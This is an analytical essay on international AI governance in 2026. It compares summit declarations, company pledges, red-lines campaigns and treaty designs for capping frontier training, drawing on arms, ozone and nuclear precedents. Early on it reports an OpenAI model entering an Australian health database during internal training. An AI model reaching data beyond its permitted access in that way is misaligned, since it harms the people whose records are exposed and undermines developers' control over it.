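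It is odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, because a company can test its own models but cannot oblige its competitors to do the same, and it can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Governments can make testing mandatory, but the two with authority over most frontier developers did not sign. The European Union could require tests for models sold in Europe, which would give the request some force.

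The term "pre-deployment" also leaves a gap, because a company could fully comply with a rule on pre-deployment testing and still cause an incident during internal training or evaluation. OpenAI's model entered the health database during an internal training and evaluation exercise, before any deployment. Australia's prime minister disclosed that breach in the same month that he signed the Call.

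The passage on thresholds is the closest any 2026 text in the table comes to a limit on frontier AI, but it is still far from one. UN members would first have to explore the idea of an institution, then agree to create it, and then someone would have to set the thresholds. The Call does not specify who would set them or who would decide that a model had crossed one. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. In the terms used earlier, the leaders named a fairly light duty without saying at what level of capability it begins.

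A duty to meet might still be worth having. A company that finds its model has become much more dangerous can currently keep the finding to itself or mention it in a technical report. Under the Call's proposal, governments would have to meet at short notice after such a finding. A developer state could agree to that without giving up any training runs.

The Call also supports the tightening argument to some extent. States with few or no frontier developers wrote a text about thresholds when neither developer state was offering one. Several signatories are developing countries, and the text addresses their interests too. The leaders promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits, and wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They still included thresholds, so a strict text can also offer access,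 at least when both are only requests.

### The November declaration that companies signed

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

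Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call for Control. The declaration added France, Japan and Britain, as well as companies, but the Call's other fifteen signatory countries, including Germany, Kenya and South Africa, did not sign it. The declaration also left out the Call's capability thresholds and proposed institution. Its signatories praised the Call and committed themselves to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems. On a new mechanism for cooperating over incidents, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

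The developers' own pledges vary a good deal in strength.

| Subject | What the developers pledged | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much, when and to whom |
| Outside evaluation | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | To have mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
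| Removal of safeguards | To acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | What they would do about it |
| Internal governance | To work on a clear structure with independent oversight | Any deadline or minimum standard |

The developers' pledge to support outside evaluation has a further condition, that the support be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that carried on as before could claim to have kept this pledge, so the pledge may have no depth.

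The shutdown pledge is better because it covers training and internal use, which the Call's request for pre-deployment testing does not. It would therefore apply to a model like the one that got into the Australian database. But it only requires a developer to be able to stop a model. It would have been stronger if the signatories had named a capability or an incident that obliged a developer to stop one.

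Seven weeks after Sam Altman asked the Security Council for strong evidence of safety before companies build new systems, OpenAI signed a declaration that contained no such condition. Altman may have wanted a rule that applied to every developer, and he would have had good reason not to accept it alone. The declaration could not provide such a rule because it did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

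All the signatories also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. How strict this is depends on those authorities, although it sounds like the strictest sentence in the declaration. A developer in a country with weak rules could comply fully. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most important national authority is the American government, which did not sign and has shown little interest in new standards of this kind.

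Even so, the declaration differs from the other texts in the table in having companies as signatories. The United States can decline to sign a text, but it did not stop American companies from signing this one. The declaration binds no state, so its coverage by state is zero. Counted by developer, it covers some of the most important frontier training in the United States and none in China.

Seoul had already sought commitments directly from companies in 2024, and by one measure it did better, since Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu all made those commitments but are missing from the 2026 list. Several of the nine companies that signed in Paris do not train general-purpose frontier models. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators. The number of company signatories is therefore a poor guide to how much frontier development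 the declaration covers.

The companies may have weakened the declaration. They had an obvious interest in doing so, and the difference between the Call and the declaration fits that explanation. But France, Japan and Britain had not signed the Call either, and any of them might have objected to thresholds or a new institution. The two texts also had different purposes. The Call made requests of other people, while the declaration contained promises that its signatories would have to keep themselves. People are usually bolder in requests than in promises, regardless of who takes part in the negotiations.

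### Size, membership and chance

The table has seven texts besides the UN summary, which nobody signed. Only two, the Seoul statement (28 signatories) and the Call for Control (21), mention capability thresholds. Both had mid-sized groups of signatories. Neither the smallest group, with two parties, nor the largest, with 88, agreed on a public threshold.

Whether a text mentions a threshold is more closely related to which states joined than to how many did. The United States and China both joined three of the texts (Bletchley, New Delhi and their own bilateral deal), and none of these mentions a threshold. Each of the other four lacked at least one developer state, and two of them mention thresholds. Underdal's law predicts this, since a pivotal party that does not want a threshold can keep it out of a text whether there are two parties or 88.

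The evidence for this is thin. If thresholds were unrelated to who signed, two threshold texts placed at random among the seven would both fall in the group of four 29% of the time. The seven texts are also not independent, since the same governments appear repeatedly and the later texts borrow from the earlier ones.

Self-selection further weakens the comparison. Leaders signed the Call for Control because they already liked it, so the text shows what willing leaders will sign, not what they would accept in a negotiation with the United States and China. The rest of the pattern fits the model of opt-in treaties, which predicts that a stricter text attracts governments with little AI development to stop.

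Politics also moved quickly, so a country's position in any one row of the table may reflect that month's circumstances more than its lasting preferences. Britain refused to sign the February 2025 statement, did not join the Call in September 2026, and signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had meanwhile said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In July 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as drifting apart, but in September they announced a dialogue.

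Another problem is that none of the texts is binding. Governments will sign stricter wording when they do not expect to have to follow it. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a fairly strict recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Some of those members practise mass surveillance, so the recommendation is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty with inspectors.

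The table therefore gives little support to the claim that more signatories make a text weaker. It somewhat better supports the claim that a text gets weaker when the developer states, or the developers, must agree to it. Leaving them out allows stricter wording but loses most of the coverage, at least until they are brought in.

### The red lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It had more than 200 signatories at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of those companies' chief executives. By the campaign's own count, more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations now support it, including Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

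The organisers recommend red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, arguing that even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. This argument has some merit, because a text that the least willing party can accept is weak only if that party wants little. If the United States and China were both truly afraid of AI-designed pandemics, the looser of their preferred limits could still be strict.

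It is hard to turn a shared fear into a shared limit. The campaign held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up at each, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction. This agreement covered only which risks are of concern. The organisers do not endorse particular red lines and leave that choice to scientists and diplomats, and no government at the workshops had to accept a level at which a developer must stop.

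They had also proposed a route to the deadline. Comparing it with the record so far shows how far behind governments are.

| Step the campaign proposed | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Endorse initial red lines in New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed voluntary principles |
| Define clear and verifiable red lines through the UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Left the co-chairs to summarise the discussion |
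| Start treaty negotiations through a UN resolution or a statement by willing states, by the end of 2026 | Asked UN members to explore an institution, in the Call for Control |

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted when the appeal was launched that it was unlikely to change much, mainly because of American opposition. The Trump administration had already complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The prediction has held up well on formal limits. The article did not foresee the bilateral channel that the administration agreed to a year later, but that channel contains no red line.

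By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached the kind of agreement it wanted. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on them to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A framework completed on that schedule would arrive about eleven months after the campaign's deadline and might not contain a threshold.

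## Rules and treaty designs that admit many states without weakening the limit

Governments that take up Guterres's proposed framework could open it to every country without letting the least willing one set the limit, but they would have to change the voting rule, the forum, the duties, the way states choose the threshold, or the default outcome. States have tried all of these in other treaties, with mixed results.

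### Voting after consensus fails

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from pistols to warships. The United States had agreed to the negotiations on condition that they ran by consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block the final text on 28 March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty took effect in December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it.

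The vote saved the Arms Trade Treaty but did not make it stricter, because delegates had written the text to satisfy the large exporters. Ammunition, which the United States had wanted to leave out, is regulated less strictly than guns. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020, so a state that does not support a treaty at first may still join later.

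A majority vote would affect the text more if negotiators expected it from the start. In the earlier example with five developer states and ten others, a two-thirds vote leads to a limit of 55, while consensus leads to 10. If everyone knew the talks would go to such a vote, the state whose ideal limit is 10 could no longer hold the text down by threatening to block it. But it could stay out of the treaty, or refuse to start negotiating without a promise of consensus, as the United States did over arms sales. The United States would probably do the same over a capability threshold.

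An "all but one" rule requires less of a reluctant power, but it would not have been enough to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty, which three states opposed. It may be more useful for enforcement. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (now the OSCE) allowed its members to act without a state's consent if that state grossly violated its commitments. They suspended Yugoslavia six months later.

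Under a similar rule, the United States would need the support of one ally to block a finding that an American company had crossed a capability threshold. Each developer state would gain a way to act on the other's violations but lose some protection against false accusations. That trade is more attractive than giving up a veto over the threshold itself.

### Adjusting a limit for every party

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

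They could move this fast because the protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An amendment, which can add a new chemical, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and it binds every party about six months after the official notice. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

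The governments have never needed the vote. The possibility of one may still have influenced them, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

A similar rule for AI could require two thirds of all parties and a majority of the developer states. Applied to the invented example, it gives these limits:

| Decision rule | Five developer states | With ten stricter states | With one more state at 5 |
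|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Two thirds, including most developer states | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The ten strict newcomers tighten the limit, and the state that wants almost no limit doesn't weaken it. The newcomers can't tighten it beyond what most developer states will support, which should make the rule easier for those states to accept.

A majority of two states is both of them, so if only the United States and China counted as developer states, each would keep its veto. The rule would help only if the group had at least three members, and both countries would care which state was the third.

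Ozone was also an easier problem than AI. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, which made stricter limits cheaper to meet. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Rich countries set up a fund of $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. A stricter AI threshold may instead become more expensive over time, as the models it forbids become more valuable. Developer states would be more likely to accept adjustments if the treaty limited the size of each one, for example by letting a vote tighten the threshold only a little each year.

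### Leaving the consensus forum

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it and did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

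The treaty seems to have affected some countries that never joined. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped, including Egypt and Israel, which are not parties. Some of this change began before the treaty, as the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992. War has weakened the ban. Russia, which never joined, has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

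Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for frontier AI, because few states have them and those states value them highly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and that none of them has nuclear weapons. If states without frontier developers wrote a strict cap on frontier training alone, probably only states like them would sign it. A ban on AI impersonation would be more like the ban on mines, since the signatories would be restraining people in their own countries.

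Willing states could put pressure on developers by refusing to buy models from any company that exceeded their threshold. This would work best if the European Union took part, because few companies would want to lose its market. The signatories would also lose access to the best models, at least for a while.

Another option is a smaller forum that includes the developer states. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to pursue global guardrails against losing control of AI, and says Britain needs the United States and China on board. The G20 also works by consensus, so moving there would remove about 170 potential vetoes but keep those of the United States and China, which matter most.

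### Different duties for different states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has 190 parties but does not treat them equally. Five may keep their nuclear weapons, while the rest must not acquire any and must accept inspections. On disarmament, the five promised only to negotiate in good faith.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls to stop the spread of advanced chips.

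The United States might well accept such an arrangement, since it already restricts chip exports. The NPT puts its strictest duties on the states without the weapons, but a limit on frontier training has to restrain the states that already have developers. An AI treaty that copied the NPT too closely would be the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. Unequal duties can keep many states in the treaty without loosening the threshold only if the heaviest duties fall on the states with developers.

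Those states will want something in return. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* models a "founder" that pays other states to join an agreement and must choose between the wasteful uniform offer and the costly separate deals described earlier.

Suppose a founder wants twelve states to join. Ten would each join for 1 unit, perhaps in the form of help with testing models. A chip supplier wants 6 units and a developer state wants 20. Every agreement takes 2 units to negotiate, whatever its size.

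| Design | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty, same offer to all | 12 × 20 + 2 | 242 |
| Twelve separate deals | 10 × 1 + 6 + 20 + 12 × 2 | 60 |
| One treaty offering 1 unit, plus two side deals | (12 × 1 + 2) + (5 + 2) + (19 + 2) | 42 |

The design that takes the fewest resources is a modest treaty for everyone, with extra deals for the two states whose participation is hardest to secure. Thompson and Verdier find the same mixture in the nuclear field, where the United States has added bilateral security guarantees to a treaty that nearly everyone has joined. Their model also implies that the uniform part of such an arrangement will usually require little of its members, and that the more demanding commitments will come from the side deals.

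The founder in the model can also leave out any state whose membership would bring more disadvantages than benefits. The states left out are the ones that would lose most by complying. For a limit on frontier training, those are the developer states, and the limit would do very little without them. The founder therefore has to give them what they ask for or find another way to change their minds.

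Tailored deals also depend on knowing what each state would accept. If the founder can't tell, every state has a reason to exaggerate what it needs in return for joining. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the founder should then make every state the same offer. Outsiders can estimate what inspections would cost a state by counting its large data centres, but they would find it much harder to check a government's claim that a training cap would ruin its military plans.

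Some developer states may want to end their disadvantage more than they want a payment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. A threshold that stopped American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up to the same level would meet China's objection, but it would also give the United States a good reason to refuse.

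### Starting with a framework

Governments can agree on aims and institutions first and leave the binding numbers to a later protocol. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on the ozone layer but, as Finke points out, did not require them to cut any emissions. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. After the climate convention of 1992, governments took five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol.

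Starting with a framework and adding a protocol later makes it easy to admit many states because the framework requires little of them. Developer states would probably accept it for the same reason. But the framework usually determines how states will decide on the protocol. The climate convention left its voting rule unsettled, and its parties have needed consensus ever since. States that want a strict AI limit should therefore care more about a framework's decision rule than about its statement of aims.

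Two years is also a long time in AI. Finke suggests reversing the order, so that a limit on the computing power used in training takes effect at once and the parties decide later when to relax it.

The United States and China could also begin without a joint treaty. Brookings suggests their 2024 statements on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons as a possible model. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy. Such statements are easy to arrange and give other countries something to join later, but they can't produce a limit that either side doesn't already want.

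### Waiting for the states that matter

A treaty can be written to take effect only once particular states have joined. A reluctant government then doesn't have to restrain itself while its rival carries on, so it may accept a stricter text than it otherwise would. Any number of other states can sign without affecting the condition.

The choice of condition matters a lot.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
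|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals | In force 15 months after adoption |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force after more than seven years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Still not in force after 30 years |
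| Council of Europe convention on AI | 5 ratifications, 3 of them by member states | Can take effect without a developer state |

Like the Arms Trade Treaty, the test-ban treaty went to the General Assembly after it was blocked in a consensus forum, in this case by India in 1996. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty could enter into force only once 44 named states with nuclear reactors had all ratified it. India was one of them, so it could still keep the treaty from taking effect. Nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so it is still not in force.

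Conditions based on a share of the activity give fewer states a veto, but they can still make one state indispensable. The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's 55% condition. After it refused to ratify, the others could not meet the condition without Russia, which produced about 17%. Russia delayed ratifying until late 2004 and obtained European support for joining the WTO.

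The Council of Europe's convention has the opposite weakness. Its condition for entering into force, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is easy to meet, but meeting it does not show how much of the world's AI the convention covers.

A treaty limiting frontier training should name very few states that must ratify before it takes effect. If each named state had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, a treaty that named two would take effect 81% of the time, and one that named 44 only about 1%. Naming only the United States and China would give each a veto, but either can already make such a limit useless by staying out. This requirement would at least assure each that the other was bound.

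### Letting experts set the threshold

States could agree that nobody may train a sufficiently dangerous model and leave experts to decide what counts as one. Drug control works partly in this way. Under a 1961 convention, the World Health Organization recommends how strictly states should control a drug, and a UN commission of 53 states votes on the recommendation. The result binds all of the convention's more than 180 parties. In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis out of the strictest category. It adopted none of the WHO's other five recommendations on cannabis, so the experts controlled only what the commission voted on.

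Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give experts more power by requiring a pause in development when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The paper behind it, Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), reviews other recent treaty proposals and the risk thresholds they use.

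Under the proposal, reluctant diplomats would have no say over the threshold. But the British and American institutes are part of their governments, so a developer state could try to influence its own institute's verdict. The effect of that influence would depend largely on whether one institute could trigger a pause or all of them had to agree.

Finke expects governments to resist letting experts decide when a limit can be relaxed. Governments might worry more about unemployment than the experts do and less about rogue AI, or have a different tolerance for risk. In Finke's plan, an expert organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing a limit, but the parties would have to accept them. If unanimous acceptance seemed unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

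Two draft treaties show that the voting rule still matters after states have created an expert body. Both let the body's director change thresholds for training compute immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a council of states approves it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) leaves that decision to the United States and China. *Article III*, part of a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives it to a much larger council.

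| Feature | Superintelligence agreement | *Article III* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones |
| Approval of a new threshold | Both must agree | Majority, if there is no consensus within 24 hours |
| Fewest votes that could approve it | 2 of 2 | 6, if only the minimum of 10 members attend and all vote |
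| Position of other parties | The council may invite them to debate | Each has a vote in a general conference and can stand for election |

If the council had two members, each with a veto, the limit would be only as strict as the less willing developer state would allow. Admitting more countries to the treaty would neither weaken nor tighten it. If the council had fifteen members and decided by majority vote, the limit would follow the preference of the median member, which would usually be a state without frontier developers. That could make the limit considerably stricter, or looser if most members cared more about access to new models.

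Developer states would find the two-member council much easier to accept. The United States seems very unlikely to let six other countries decide what OpenAI may train. China might be more open to a permanent institution, since according to Völkerrechtsblog it was the first major power to propose one dedicated to AI, in July 2025. But China might still not accept being outvoted by the other members.

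If both developer states wanted a real limit, their vetoes would matter less. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Better audits would make restraint safer for both sides. An institution built on audits would still need a voting rule, because someone would have to set the threshold and decide what to do when an audit showed that a developer had crossed it.

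### What the UN's scientific panel can do

The UN already has an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked it for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and restricted its work to non-military AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Panel is explicitly non-political and must present its findings at every session of the Global Dialogue. The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun issuing briefs on particular subjects.

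The Panel can therefore report that models have become able to design dangerous viruses and say how confident scientists are in that finding. It can't tell governments where to set a threshold, and it has no power to order a developer to stop.

The Panel's findings could still affect a limit by changing what governments want. The scientific review before the Paris Agreement had no power over any emitter, but it helped the island states win the 1.5°C goal. A clear finding might similarly persuade a reluctant developer state, although the American government has already distanced itself from UN language about the Panel.

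Governments that wanted to give experts the power to set thresholds would have to negotiate it separately. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue acknowledged that states still disagree about the "institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must seek common understandings before a UN review in September 2027.

### Changing what happens when nobody agrees

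Some nuclear treaties lapse and others stay in force. The New START treaty of 2010 capped American and Russian strategic weapons for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments extended it in 2021. It expired in February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its participation, and no treaty replaced it. The NPT also began with a fixed term, 25 years, but in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, so it continues without any further decision.

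Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement to limit AI training, during which the new expert organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end of the term, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed term would make it easier for developer states to join, because none would be committing itself forever. But it would let the least willing party end the limit by refusing to extend it. Finke also sees a danger that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand.

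Governments would not accept a limit that could be lifted only by unanimous agreement unless they had a way to withdraw. Finke would let a party withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

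Even a permanent limit on computing power can weaken as training becomes more efficient. The superintelligence agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but it also cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit three years into the treaty could match one that used 27 times as much computing power when the treaty began. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would raise the multiple to about 216.

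The draft restricts research into better training methods to prevent this, and acknowledges that the restriction is controversial. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless all the parties agreed to stop. A state that wanted to keep the limit strict could then do so by withholding its agreement.

The same draft would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10²² operations began. This is a clever use of the veto, which in most negotiations lets a state block the limit itself. Under this rule, each developer state could halt its rival's larger projects but would have to accept the same interference in its own.

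Neither government seems likely to agree to that soon. The draft concedes that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt development. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, the default would matter even more. A limit that lapsed after two years would come up for renewal when governments' fear had begun to fade, whereas a permanent one would stay in force without renewal.

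### Binding states that have not agreed

All the designs so far let a state refuse to join, and most let it leave. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues that international law gives this freedom too much weight, because it blocks many reforms that would help nearly all states. He calls this the consent problem, and it gets worse as more states take part.

The usual defence of consent is that states will ignore rules they never accepted. Guzman, like Downs and colleagues, considers high compliance a poor measure of success. A rule that some states break can still do good. Soldiers commit war crimes in almost every major conflict, but the prohibition is worth having if they commit fewer because of it. Consent also doesn't guarantee compliance. Developing countries accepted the WTO's intellectual property rules because joining required it, and many then complied poorly.

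Guzman also observes that the law affects bargaining even when nobody enforces it. A country with a legal right to pollute a river can demand payment for stopping. If the law forbade the pollution, the country downstream would have the stronger position. By the same reasoning, if a rule forbade training uncontrollable AI, a developer state might no longer be able to expect a reward for agreeing to stop.

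Whaling provides some evidence both for and against adopting limits by majority vote. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Norway used its right to object and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Even so, the moratorium reduced whaling enormously.

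This is less comforting for frontier training, where a single developer that ignored the rule could cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Powerful states can also leave treaties they accepted, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. They would have even less reason to respect a threshold that other countries had imposed.

Guzman recommends that states give more weight to the non-binding norms of international organisations and tribunals, but does not propose that majorities write binding treaties for everyone. For AI, giving these norms more weight might mean treating a General Assembly resolution on capability thresholds as a standard against which developer states had to account for their conduct. This would place little burden on them, and would probably have little effect on a state determined to ignore it.

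The UN Security Council can bind countries that have not agreed. In 2004 its fifteen members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could likewise require all 193 members to report large data centres and block illegal shipments of chips. But the United States and China could each veto such a resolution, so the Council could not force them to accept a limit. Once both had agreed to one, it could extend that limit to almost every other country.

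### The designs compared

The table shows the probable effect of each design on a limit on frontier training.

| Design | Strictness | Breadth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote if consensus fails | Higher if negotiators expect the vote; otherwise little change | High | Low if the outvoted developer states stay out |
| All but one | Higher only against a lone objector | High | Falls sharply if the objector is a developer state that leaves |
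| Adjustment by two thirds, including most developer states | Can rise over time; with two developer states, both keep a veto | High | High while no developer state withdraws |
| Treaty among willing states in another forum | High | Medium | Close to zero at first |
| Different duties and side deals | Unchanged if developer states keep the heaviest duties | High | High if the side deals satisfy developer states |
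| Framework first, protocol later | None until the protocol | High | None until the protocol |
| Entry into force only once the United States and China join | Can be higher, because neither restrains itself alone | High | Nearly complete, or none |
| Expert threshold, with vetoes for the United States and China | As strict as the less willing of the two allows | High if other states accept having no vote | High |
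| Expert threshold, with a majority vote in a larger council | Follows the median council member | High | Low if developer states refuse to join |
| Limit that lapses unless all renew it | Falls to nothing if one party refuses | High, because joining commits states to little | High until it expires |
| Limit that stands until all agree to lift it | Protects a strict limit but makes one harder to adopt | Lower, because joining is riskier | High unless a developer state withdraws |
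| Binding states without their consent | Potentially high on paper | Universal on paper | Low if developer states ignore it |
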